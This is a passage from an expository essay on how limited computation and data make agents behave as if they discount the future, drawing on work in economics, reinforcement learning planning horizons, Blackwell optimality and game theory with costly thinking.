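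The shape of the curve now depends on how much computation it takes to examine a part. Suppose examining each part takes one step of computation for every time step until the event, and the forecaster has 100 steps of computation to use on the event. It can examine all 20 parts of an event up to five time steps away, 10 parts at ten time steps and 2 parts at fifty, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1. Doubling its computation would double the last two weights. If examining a part takes the same amount of computation at every delay after the present, the forecaster examines the same number of parts each time, so the weight drops once, between now and later, and then stays flat.

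The weights fall exponentially if the effort of examining the future grows by a constant factor with each step. Suppose total effort rises with the square of the number of parts examined, each part adds the same benefit, and each further step of delay raises the effort by 5 percent. The best number of parts to examine falls by about 5 percent per step, as if γ were 0.95. If the effort rose tenfold with every step, as it does in a search tree with ten options at each point, the weight would fall to a tenth of its previous value at each step, which is close to a chess program's cut-off. Gabaix and Laibson say they have no evidence on which effort function is realistic.

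### Larger stakes buy a clearer picture

In the basic model the noise is the same whether the event is trivial or momentous. Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, let the agent decide how accurately to simulate. They measure accuracy by how much information a signal carries about the true value. For a signal with noise variance σ²t, this is

R = ½ ln(1 + P/(σ²t))

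They then assume that the agent seeks more information when the reward r is larger and less when it is further away, according to the rule

R = ½ ln(1 + β|r|/t)

Here β measures how strongly the stakes affect the agent's effort. Setting the two expressions equal gives σ² = P/(β|r|), so α = 1/(β|r|). With β = 0.1, a reward of 100 gives α = 0.1 and a weight of 0.50 at ten steps. Increasing the reward tenfold, to 1,000, has the same effect as averaging ten simulations, giving α = 0.01 and a weight of 0.91.

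The model thus reproduces the magnitude effect, in which people are more patient about large sums than small ones. But Gershman and Bhui chose the second rule rather than deriving it from the computation required. A rule in which effort fell faster or more slowly with delay would produce a different curve.

α does not depend on the prior's variance P, because this agent tolerates proportionally more noise when events vary more. If the noise were fixed, a prior with five times the variance would cut α to a fifth. Gershman and Bhui gave 221 people choices in which the later rewards had a variance of either about 1 or about 5, and found no difference in how steeply people discounted rewards of a given size. This favours their version over one with fixed noise, provided that people based their prior on the rewards they saw in the experiment.

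Their other evidence is mixed. Their model fitted the choices of 1,284 Mexican students better than the alternatives they tried, but in their own experiment a more flexible hyperbolic model did better. All the choices were hypothetical. They also acknowledge that the model has trouble with losses. It implies that more distant losses should bother people less, but dread can make people want to get a loss over with, and research has found that the magnitude effect reverses for losses.

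A more general difficulty is that the agent has to know roughly how large a reward is before it decides how carefully to simulate it. That is easy when the choice is between two sums of money. But when the size of a distant outcome is uncertain, the agent may skip the simulation that would have shown the outcome to be important.

### Does the noise grow with delay?

The forecaster neglects later events more than earlier ones only if N(t)/P grows with delay. Gabaix and Laibson assume that N(t) grows and P stays constant. If distant events varied more than near ones, and this variation grew in proportion to the noise, the weight would not fall with delay.

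Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* measured how forecast errors grow with delay, using data from eight randomised trials of aid programmes such as cash grants and deworming. The forecasts came from a statistical method that predicts a programme's long-run effects from its early results. The method uses no prior, so its output resembles the forecaster's raw signal. Rethink Priorities compared forecasts of the same result from different distances so that hard questions would not cluster at one delay. For example, it compared predictions of deworming's ten-year effect on income made from two years of data and from six. The noise rose gradually and roughly linearly over delays of 1 to 20 years, although there were too few data to rule out a curve.

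This supports the hyperbolic case fairly well, at least over two decades. But much of the noise in such forecasts comes from missing evidence, and running the same method more often would not reduce that noise. The study therefore supports the assumption about noise but does not show that limited computation causes the noise.

de Silva and Thesmar looked at human forecasters. They compared analysts' forecasts of US companies' earnings with statistical forecasts made from public data. The analysts were more accurate one year ahead and less accurate two and three years ahead. What they knew beyond the public data was as useful at three years as at one, but both the noise and the bias in their forecasts grew about linearly.

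These are finished forecasts, however, and a forecaster that gives its simulation less weight also passes less of the simulation's noise into the forecast. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the variance of the noise remaining in the estimate is P × αt/(1 + αt)². It rises until the delay reaches 1/α, where the simulation gets half the weight, and then falls, because distant estimates all settle near µ. The analysts' growing noise fits this model only if they still gave their own simulations more than half the weight at three years.

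The bias is harder to reconcile with the model. If a forecaster combined its evidence correctly, nobody could predict its errors from what it already knew. De Silva and Thesmar propose that when an accurate forecast is hard to make, analysts use a rough default that is noisy and too close to the company's current earnings. Their proposal would also explain why analysts disagree more about later years, whereas forecasters with the same fixed prior would eventually agree more about distant events, because their forecasts would all approach µ.

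The review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* describes a second Bayesian model, in which people are unsure how long the delay is rather than what the reward will be worth. This kind of noise can change the shape of a discount curve, but it couldn't by itself make a patient agent neglect future rewards, because a patient agent doesn't care when a reward comes. The length of the delay would matter to such an agent only if it affected whether the reward will come.

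How hard it is to plan for a reward may also depend on how obvious the choices leading to it are, rather than on its delay. *Noisy Foresight*, by Anujit Chakraborty and Chad Kendall, reports an experiment in which people had to predict only their own later choices. Most could not do so well enough to make good decisions, according to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026). In the model that best explained their behaviour, people expect to make more mistakes when their later options have similar payoffs. On that account, a reward many steps away can be easier to plan for than one two steps away, if every choice leading to the distant reward is obvious and the next choice leading to the nearer one is between options with similar payoffs.

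## A planner that learns its model from little data

The forecaster judged one event at a time, but most decisions come in sequences, where each action changes what the agent can do next. A planner therefore needs a model of where its actions lead. A model learned from a few observations will contain errors, which can distort the planner's estimates of later rewards far more than its estimate of the next one. Such a planner can sometimes do better by giving most weight to near rewards when it plans, even if its performance is judged by a standard that values distant rewards highly.

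### Two discount factors

Researchers usually describe a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns one action to each state, so with 10 states and 2 actions there are 2^10 = 1,024 policies. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

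*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two discount factors. The first, γ_task, is part of the task and defines how good a policy is, and the planner can't change it. The second, γ_plan, is a setting in the planning method that the planner can choose. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps at 0.99 and 2 steps at 0.5.

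Their planner estimates the probabilities by counting. If an action led to a certain state in three trials out of five, the planner puts the probability at 0.6. It then uses γ_plan to find the policy that would be best if its estimates were exactly right. The planning loss is how much worse this policy does than the best possible one when both are evaluated in the true problem with γ_task. Jiang and colleagues found that a γ_plan smaller than γ_task can reduce this loss, so it can be worth using even when computation is unlimited and there is no need to save it.

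### How a long horizon magnifies errors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Each leads either to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a room that gives no reward. Both doors have a one-half chance of leading to the rewarding room, but the agent doesn't know this and has seen only five trials of each. The left door also gives an immediate reward of 1, so it is the better choice.

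At γ = 0.99, the reward room is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 units. One more success for the right door raises its estimated chance of leading there by 0.2 and its estimated value by 19.8 units, far more than the left door's reward of 1 unit. So the agent picks the right door whenever that door succeeded more often in the trials, which happens 38 percent of the time. At γ = 0.5, the reward room is worth only 1 unit. The right door could at most tie, and only if it succeeded in all five trials and the left door in none, so the agent almost always chooses correctly.

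Now suppose the right door really does lead to the rewarding room 60 percent of the time. With γ_task = 0.99, it is better by 0.1 × 99 − 1 = 8.9 units. A planner with γ_plan = 0.99 picks it about half the time, and one with γ_plan = 0.5 almost never does. The short horizon keeps the agent from acting on chance patterns in its data, but also from acting on real ones. Missing a real pattern loses a lot of reward here, so the short horizon is better overall only if fewer than about one problem in thirteen has a real pattern like this.

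### A lower factor as distrust of the model

A planner can get the same protection by keeping the long horizon and trusting its model less. Suppose it blends its estimated probabilities with a uniform guess, so that at each step it expects to land in a completely random state with probability ε. The expected value of the next state is then

(1 − ε) × (expected value according to the model) + ε × (average value of all states)

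The second part is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it can't affect the choice. The model's prediction has a weight of γ_task(1 − ε), so the planner chooses exactly as if that were its discount factor. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this equivalence. For example, a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses the same policy as one with a factor of 0.99 that expects to land in a random state 49.5 percent of the time.

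The patient forecaster did something similar when it moved its estimates toward a prior. By default, the planner assumes that every action leads to the same mixture of states, so distant rewards no longer affect which action it chooses.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) found a related equivalence for agents that learn the values of states directly from experience, without building a model. For a standard learning rule, lowering the discount factor from γ_task to γ_plan has the same effect as scaling up the rewards and penalizing large value estimates. The penalty is λ times the square of each estimate, with λ = (γ_task − γ_plan)/(2γ_plan), and it pulls estimates toward zero. It applies each time the agent learns from a state, so rarely visited states get less of it, although their estimates may benefit most from it. In experiments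 on small grid worlds, a lower factor helped most when data were scarce and spread evenly over the states. An ordinary penalty on large parameters helped about as much, so discounting is only one of several ways to get this benefit.

### Fewer policies to choose from

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a short horizon by analogy with overfitting. A statistician who tries thousands of complicated curves on ten data points will find one that fits almost perfectly but predicts badly, because it fits the noise. Considering only simple curves reduces this risk. A planner that uses a poor model to pick the best of many policies runs the same risk, and a lower γ_plan reduces it by limiting the policies the planner can choose from.

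To show this, Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the policies that could be optimal at a given discount factor γ for some choice of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy, unless two actions tie for the best reward in some state. No policy leaves this set as γ rises. With S states and A actions, the set contains at least A^(S−2) policies once γ is close enough to 1, provided the best available reward is not the same in every state. They call this "almost all" of the A^S policies, but with two actions the guarantee covers only a quarter of them, or 256 out of 1,024 in a problem with 10 states.

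The proof that the set never loses a policy as γ rises uses a slower version of the world, in which the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves as before. An agent with γ = 0.9 ranks all policies in this slower world exactly as an agent with γ = 0.5 ranks them in the original. So any policy that can be best at γ = 0.5 under some set of transition probabilities can also be best at γ = 0.9.

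### A bound on the loss

The paper turns this argument into a guarantee. Suppose the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and has seen each action n times in each state. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_task − γ_plan)/((1 − γ_task)(1 − γ_plan)) + (2R/(1 − γ_plan)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

where Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ_plan. The first term is the cost of the short horizon, which the planner would face even with a perfect model. It equals R times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1 − γ_task) − 1/(1 − γ_plan), and disappears when the factors are equal. The second term is the cost of errors in the model. It shrinks as data accumulate and grows with γ_plan, partly because more policies are in the running and partly because the errors affect more steps and larger sums of reward.

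Suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ_task = 0.99. The planner has 10 observations of each action in each state and uses γ_plan = 0.5, with δ = 0.05. The first term is 100 − 2 = 98. If all 1,024 policies could be optimal, the second term is 8 × √(13.6/20) = 6.6. The bound is therefore about 105, which guarantees nothing because every policy earns between 0 and 100. With γ_plan = 0.99, the bound is about 16,500.

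The bound improves slowly with more data. Even with 270,000 observations of each action in each state, no choice of γ_plan brings it below about 75. Actual losses are much smaller. In the sample problem for which Jiang and colleagues plot the loss, it stays at around 5 or less with only a few dozen to a few hundred observed steps in total. The bound shows whether each of the two losses rises or falls with γ_plan, but it is too loose to use for choosing γ_plan.

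The number of policies also has little effect on the bound in a problem this small. Raising Π from 1 to 1,024 increases the second term by 43 percent, whereas raising γ_plan from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the factor in front of the square root by 2,500. The number of policies matters more in larger problems, because its logarithm can grow in proportion to the number of states.

### The best factor rises with the data

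For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states, and γ_task was 0.99. The planner learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of 10 random actions each. The smallest data sets contained an average of 2.5 samples of each action in each state, and the largest contained 25. For every problem, the researchers used 1,000 data sets of each size, tried eleven planning factors from 0 to 0.99, and recorded which gave the smallest loss.

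The best factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65 at all four sizes. Even 0.65 corresponds to a horizon of only about 3 steps, compared with 100 for the task. These averages probably exaggerate how short the horizon had to be, because several factors can produce equally good policies and the researchers broke ties at random. The losses are better evidence. A planner with γ_plan = 0.99 did relatively badly with few trajectories, and one with γ_plan = 0.3 did relatively badly with many.

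In this experiment the planner had limited data but all the computation it needed. A second experiment reversed this. The program knew the rules of its task exactly but had to plan with UCT, a search method that samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In the task, RockSample, a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks, and the program was scored on its total undiscounted reward. It sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures before each move. An intermediate search depth scored best for each number of samples, and the best depth increased with that number. So limited computation can have the same effect as limited data. A deep search spreads the samples over so many possible futures that its estimates become unreliable, and a shallower search then earns more total reward.

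### Planning with an exact model

If the model is exact and the planner can solve it fully, a short horizon has no such advantage. It saves computation at the risk of a worse policy, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, ask what makes that risk small. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds, which depends on two features of the problem. The first, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states at γ_plan. The second, δ_M, measures how much the choice of action can change where the agent goes next, from 0 for no influence to 2 for complete control. The bound is

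loss ≤ (δ_M/2) × κ(γ_task − γ_plan)/((1 − γ_task)(1 − γ_task(1 − δ_M/2)))

If δ_M = 0, nothing the agent does affects its future, so it loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. If changing the action shifts at most 10 percent of the probability between next states (δ_M = 0.2) and κ = 0.5, planning with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.99 loses at most about 22, compared with 98 under the earlier bound.

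Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems like those in the 2015 experiment and found that a planner with an exact model lost only a few percent of the achievable value on average, even when it looked no further than the next reward. The low discount factors that worked best in the 2015 experiment may therefore not carry over to tasks that require long preparation.

Lefebvre and Durand also studied agents that can't see exactly which state they are in. They merged the 10 states of each problem into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups and let the agent see only the group. With fewer groups, the horizon beyond which more patience made no difference tended to be shorter. An agent that sees only one group can't adapt its actions to its state, so it loses nothing by choosing the action with the best immediate reward.

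They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. With perfect sensors, agents with the largest factor, 0.98, earned the most reward. With a little noise, agents with smaller factors could do better, even when judged by the total time the pole stayed up, which is an undiscounted measure. With a lot of noise, no agent learned the task. Each combination of factor and noise had only ten agents.

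On other tasks, a short horizon can greatly reduce the agent's reward. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a chain of states in which a learner that counts rewards over a fixed number of steps misses a reward just beyond them. That reward can be arbitrarily large, and so can the loss. More data would not help, because the learner's objective leaves the reward out. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) likewise describes a lower discount factor as unworkable when the agent has to reach a distant goal and gets few rewards on the way.

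### A horizon for each state

A single planning factor treats the model as equally unreliable everywhere, but a model may be very accurate in familiar situations and useless elsewhere. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) therefore let the horizon vary from state to state. Their agent compares the model's predictions with what happens and learns how much error builds up over one step, two steps and so on from each state. It then gives less weight to longer predictions where it expects more error.

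Xiao and colleagues tested this in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three of them and predicted random positions in the fourth. The agent could look up to five steps ahead. It used the longer predictions in the first three rooms and learned to ignore the model in the fourth. An agent that always looked five steps ahead failed to learn the task, while the adaptive agent learned it faster than one that used no model. When the agent had to learn the model as it went along, however, the method did not help until they trained the model only on the half of the experience it predicted best.

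When this agent stops relying on its model, it uses a learned estimate of the value of everything that follows, as a chess program does where its search ends. A short planning horizon therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent gives less weight to the future.

Current systems still show the effect. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner with a learned model on four simulated control tasks and changed only how far ahead it planned. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual 6 took more than three times as long and lowered performance on three of the tasks by 9 to 86 percent. Model error may not be the only reason, because the planner tried the same number of action sequences at each horizon and so searched the longer ones less thoroughly.

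### When a discount changes no choices

A task factor of 0.99 discounts future rewards, but a mild enough discount need not change any decision. In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy, called Blackwell-optimal, also earns the highest possible long-run average reward, which is calculated without discounting.

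Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) set out the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless the values are always equal, they are equal at only a finite number of discount factors. A finite problem also has only a finite number of policies to compare. So there is a last discount factor below 1 at which any two policies change order, and above it the ranking stays the same.

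They give an example with three actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Action B gives no reward at first, then 6, then −8. Action C gives no reward at first, then 8/3, then −16/9. No other rewards follow.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 | A |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.78 | B |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | A |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A or C |
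| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 | A |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.89 | A |

When γ is above 0.75, every discounting agent picks A, as an agent with no discount would. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives a reward two steps away a weight of only 0.81, but still picks A. The table also shows that a very impatient agent can make the same choice as a very patient one while an agent in between chooses differently.

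The longer the delays in a problem, the closer the discount factor γ must be to 1. Suppose an agent can collect half a unit of reward at every step, or travel for 100 steps without reward to a place that gives 1 unit at every step from then on. The journey is better in the long run, but a discounting agent makes it only if γ^100 is greater than one half, which requires γ above 0.993. If the journey takes 1,000 steps, γ must be above 0.9993. An agent with a factor of 0.99 would therefore make neither journey, though the same factor was harmless in the previous problem.

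It is hard to guarantee in advance that a discount factor is high enough. For problems with 10 states in which all probabilities and rewards are multiples of one-tenth between 0 and 1, the general formula in Grand-Clément and Petrik's paper guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only for factors within about 10^−553 of 1. Most problems don't require a factor nearly that close to 1, and Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) prove tighter guarantees in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. But they also cite problems in which the necessary horizon grows roughly as 2^(n/3) with the number of states n, so 30 more states make it about a thousand times longer. Common planning methods take more computation as the horizon grows, so an agent with limited computation may be unable to use a factor that is certain to be harmless.

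### Choosing a discount to serve a longer aim

A planner with little data can choose its own γ_plan. Jiang and colleagues tested a method in which the planner divides its observations into three parts, learns a model from two of them, and finds the best policy for each candidate factor. It then scores these policies with γ_task on a model learned from the remaining part, repeats this with each part in turn, and keeps the factor with the best average score. The resulting losses were close to those of the best fixed factor at every amount of data. The method can still choose a poor factor, because a model learned from few observations can make the world look more predictable than it is, which gives a short-sighted policy too high a score.

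The planner judges its short horizon by the long-horizon standard. If γ_task is above the Blackwell factor, the planner is in effect using a discount to pursue an undiscounted goal. It would respond to new data differently from an impatient agent, though an observer who saw it plan at 0.5 could easily confuse the two. The planner would raise γ_plan as its model improved and, given the exact probabilities, would set γ_plan equal to γ_task. More computation alone would change nothing in the first of the two experiments, where the planner already solved its estimated model exactly, but it would lengthen the best horizon in RockSample. A planner able to rewrite itself would have reason to change γ_plan but not γ_task.

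A discount adopted for this purpose can still make the planner ignore things it knows. A planner with γ_plan = 0.5 gives a reward 20 steps away a weight of about one in a million, even if it knows every step that leads there. The patient forecaster, by contrast, gave full weight to any event whose value it learned for certain, however distant. The planner will keep neglecting the reward until it raises its discount factor or, like Xiao's agent, learns which parts of its model it can trust.

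## A player who pays for the time it takes to think

In the cases so far, a limit on computation or data led an agent to choose as if it discounted the future. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) instead starts with a discount and uses it to represent limited computation. In its games, a player's payoff shrinks with every step of computation the player uses to choose a move.

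### A discount on thinking time

A player who takes t steps of computation to choose a move receives

payoff × γ^t

This looks like exponential discounting, but t counts steps of thought instead of the delay until an outcome arrives. At γ = 0.999, a payoff that needs 1,000 steps of thought keeps 37 percent of its value. A machine ten times faster finishes those 1,000 steps in the time 100 steps took before, so the payoff keeps 90 percent. In this sense a player with a faster computer is "effectively more patient".

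Fortnow and Santhanam give the example of two players who are equally patient in real time: each one's payoff halves after a second. The first has a computer that performs a million operations per second, and the second has one that performs a trillion. The first player therefore loses roughly a millionth of the payoff per operation, and the second roughly a trillionth. An observer who knew only these two rates could not tell whether the players differed in patience or in hardware. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Fortnow and Santhanam describe the discount factor as an index of both patience and hardware.

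### The factoring game

Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob tries to find its prime factors. If he succeeds, he gets 2 and she gets 1; if he fails, the payoffs are reversed. Standard game theory ignores the effort of computing, so it predicts that Bob will always win. In practice, Alice would probably win by sending a very long number, because nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on a conventional computer.

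With the discount, Bob may do better by giving up. He gets 1 if he stops immediately and 2γ^t if he finds the factors after t steps, so finding them is better only if γ^t is greater than one half. At γ = 0.999, he has to finish within 692 steps, or about 6,930 on a machine ten times faster. If someone gave him the factors, he would win, because he would only have to copy them out.

Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as computers get faster and the loss per step approaches zero. Let ε be the share of her payoff that Alice loses per step, and δ the share that Bob loses. They assume that δ = ε^c for some c greater than 1, so Bob has the faster computer. If ε = 0.001 and c = 2, he loses a millionth of his payoff per step. Alice can write a number with nearly n = 1/ε binary digits before she loses much of her payoff, and Bob can compute for about 1/δ = n^c steps before he loses much of his.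 The outcome of the game therefore depends on whether Bob can factor a number with n digits in n^c steps.

They call a pair of programs a uniform equilibrium if neither player could gain, in the limit, by switching to another program. They prove two main results:

- If some program can factor nearly all the numbers that Alice could quickly generate, in fewer than about n^c steps, then Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium.
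- If no program can factor even a fixed share of them in about that many steps, then there is a uniform equilibrium in which Alice sends a random number and Bob gives up immediately.

When factoring is hard, there is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins. He commits to a program that will factor any number, however long it takes. Alice expects to lose no matter which number she sends, so she sends 2. Fortnow and Santhanam call this equilibrium spurious because Bob's threat isn't credible. Factoring a long number would leave him with almost nothing. The threat still supports an equilibrium because Bob's computing time doesn't reduce Alice's payoff. She gets the loser's full 1 unit even if he takes centuries to finish.

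The results also depend on penalizing players for computation time but not for memory. If Bob could pick a different program for each discount rate, he could win even when factoring is hard by using a program that contains a table of every number Alice might send, along with its factors. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the table would need about 10^301 entries. Uniform equilibrium rules out this strategy by requiring one program for all discount rates.

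Other assumptions matter less. The main results still hold if the discount is hyperbolic, and the exact payoffs do not matter as long as they are positive and Bob gains by factoring. Negative payoffs would be a problem because a player could shrink a loss by thinking longer, and so would have a reason to stall.

### Naming the largest integer

In another of their games, both players name an integer at the same time. The player with the larger integer gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If they tie, each gets 50. Without a discount the game has no equilibrium, since a player can always do better by naming a number larger than the opponent's.

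The discount changes this because long numbers take time to write. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that the discounted game has uniform equilibria, and that both players' payoffs approach zero in all of them. In the example from their slides, both players name 2^(1/ε² + 1/δ²). At ε = δ = 0.001, this number has about two million binary digits, so after the time spent writing it, each player's payoff is 50 × 0.999^2,000,000, which is practically zero. Neither player can do noticeably better by changing the number, because a smaller one loses and a larger one takes at least as long to write.

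That result requires an equilibrium to hold for any relationship between the two discount rates. A player who is known to have a much faster computer can win. Suppose Alice loses a thousandth of her payoff per step and Bob loses a millionth of his. If Bob names a number with 32,000 binary digits, he keeps about 97 percent of his payoff, while Alice would lose almost all of hers by matching him.

### The same discount in language models

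In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) used this kind of discount to train language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning.

Suppose a model can reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 90 percent of the time, or for 200 tokens and be right 60 percent of the time. The longer reasoning earns more reward only if γ is above about 0.9995. Ayoub and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy in any finite set is the most accurate one and, among equally accurate policies, the one that takes the fewest tokens to reach a correct answer. This is a version of Blackwell's result that a policy that is optimal under a mild enough discount is also optimal without one.

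In their experiments, the discount shortened one model's answers to school maths problems from 218 tokens to 170 on average, and accuracy stayed at 91 percent. Accuracy held partly because they chose the γ that gave the shortest answers among the values that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. When they tried a range of values on another model, stronger discounts shortened the answers further but could make them less accurate. Discounting the whole response, including the final answer, also did slight harm, with the model sometimes dropping zeros from long numbers.

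### A quick decision about a distant event

Fortnow and Santhanam charge each player only for their own computing. They considered also charging a player who moves early for the wait until the other player has moved and the outcome is settled, but decided against it because the player can use that time for other things. So the date of the outcome has no effect on the payoff. At γ = 0.999, a player who takes 10 steps to decide keeps 99 percent of the payoff, whether the decision concerns tonight's dinner or a forest that will mature in a century. A player who takes 1,000 steps to decide about dinner keeps 37 percent.

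Such a player neglects the future only if distant consequences take longer to work out. The table shows what percentage of a payoff remains at γ = 0.999 under three assumptions about how much thought an outcome requires.

| Delay of the outcome | 100 steps of thought at any delay | 100 steps of thought per step of delay | 100 steps of thought at first, then ten times as many for each further step of delay |
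|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 82 | 37 |
| 3 | 90 | 74 | less than 0.01 |
| 10 | 90 | 37 | 0 |
| 20 | 90 | 14 | 0 |

When the thinking time an outcome requires grows in proportion to its delay, the player treats distant outcomes like an exponential discounter with a factor of about 0.90 per step. A machine ten times faster raises that factor to 0.99. When thinking time grows tenfold with each step, as in a full tree search, the weight given to outcomes again drops almost as sharply as at a chess program's cut-off, and the faster machine moves the drop only one step further away.

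Distant events aren't always harder to predict than near ones. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead, but nobody can say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month. A player who pays for thinking time might therefore plan for the eclipse and ignore the rain.

The discount also doesn't affect which option the player prefers once it has finished thinking, because the same factor applies to every option. It can only stop the player from thinking long enough to find a distant benefit. A player with a pure time preference would give that benefit less weight even after finding it.

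### When it pays to stop thinking

Sometimes delay itself does harm. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013) describes an intensive-care program that has to decide whether to give a patient a costly treatment. The longer the program computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition, but the patient is struggling to breathe in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the program's answer by a factor that falls with delay, based on a physician's judgement of how much harm the delay does. The product rises and then falls, and the program should stop computing at the peak.

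A faster loss of value can also change which method is best. Suppose a thorough method gives an answer worth 100t/(t + 10) after t minutes, and a rougher one gives an answer worth 50t/(t + 1). A default rule immediately gives an answer worth 20. The table shows the highest value each can reach after discounting for delay.

| Value lost per minute | Thorough method | Rougher method | Default rule |
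|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 45, after 18 minutes | 38, after 7 minutes | 20 |
| 20 percent | 12, after 3 minutes | 22, after 2 minutes | 20 |
| 50 percent | 5, after 1 minute | 13, after 1 minute | 20 |

Horvitz calls this change a contraction of the decision horizon, meaning the time available for deciding, which is different from a planning horizon. His factor depends on how many minutes the computing takes, so it discounts a benefit that comes years after the treatment no more than an immediate one.

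The harm from delay may not grow steadily. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes urgency, where every moment of delay reduces the value of acting, from deadlines, where delay does little or no harm until the deadline. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) measures the harm in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

Another way to model thinking time is to subtract a fixed charge from the payoff for each step, as in the guessing game from Halpern and colleagues. How long a player thinks then depends on the stakes. Fortnow and Santhanam's discount would make Bob give up on the factoring game after 692 steps whether his payoffs were $2 and $1 or $2 million and $1 million. With a charge of a tenth of a cent per step, he would compute for up to 1,000 steps to gain an extra $1, and for up to a billion steps to gain an extra $1 million. A fixed charge can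 therefore leave a distant outcome worth a lot of thought if enough depends on it.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) states the general rule that an agent should stop computing when no computation has a positive value. A computation's value is the expected improvement in the decision, assuming the agent continues in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves a limit on the average number of computations the best policy performs. If knowing everything relevant would improve the decision by $10 and each computation costs 10 cents, the limit is 100.

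An agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early. Suppose that in the guessing game each signal is right 60 percent of the time, reading one subtracts 0.01 from the agent's score, and a correct guess adds 1. After one signal, the agent has a 60 percent chance of guessing correctly. A second signal can't improve this, because it will either agree with the first or leave the evidence evenly balanced, so the agent stops. But two more signals would raise its chance to 64.8 percent and subtract only 0.02. If it had to fix the number of signals in advance, it would do best with 11, which would give it a 75 percent chance.

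People who stop thinking about a choice often keep what they already have. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) discusses a finding that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those already enrolled in a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired professors did. One explanation is that someone who is fairly happy with a plan may reasonably decide that comparing it with the others isn't worth the effort. That person may care just as much about future medical bills as a colleague who compares every plan.

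### Losing track of the last round

A charge for computation can also make players ignore an event because it is far in the future. Halpern and Pass (2014) show this in *Algorithmic Rationality* with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5.

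Suppose one player uses tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. The opponent's best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 and leaves no later round for retaliation. But this plan requires counting the rounds, and Halpern and Pass subtract a penalty from a player's payoff for using memory. They also discount payoffs from later rounds. At a factor of 0.95 per round, the gain from defecting in round N is worth 2 × 0.95^N at the start. If the memory penalty is 0.1, counting is worthwhile only in games of up to 58 rounds. In longer games, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat and cooperate throughout.

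The result in this version depends partly on time preference. Halpern and Pass note that a similar argument works without any discount if the deduction for memory grows without limit as the game gets longer. Suppose each binary digit of a counter reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. Counting 100 rounds takes 7 digits and reduces the payoff by 1.75, which is less than the gain of 2. Counting 1,000 rounds takes 10 digits and reduces it by 2.5. The players then ignore the last round because keeping track of it would lose them more than they would gain, although they care about it as much as any other round.

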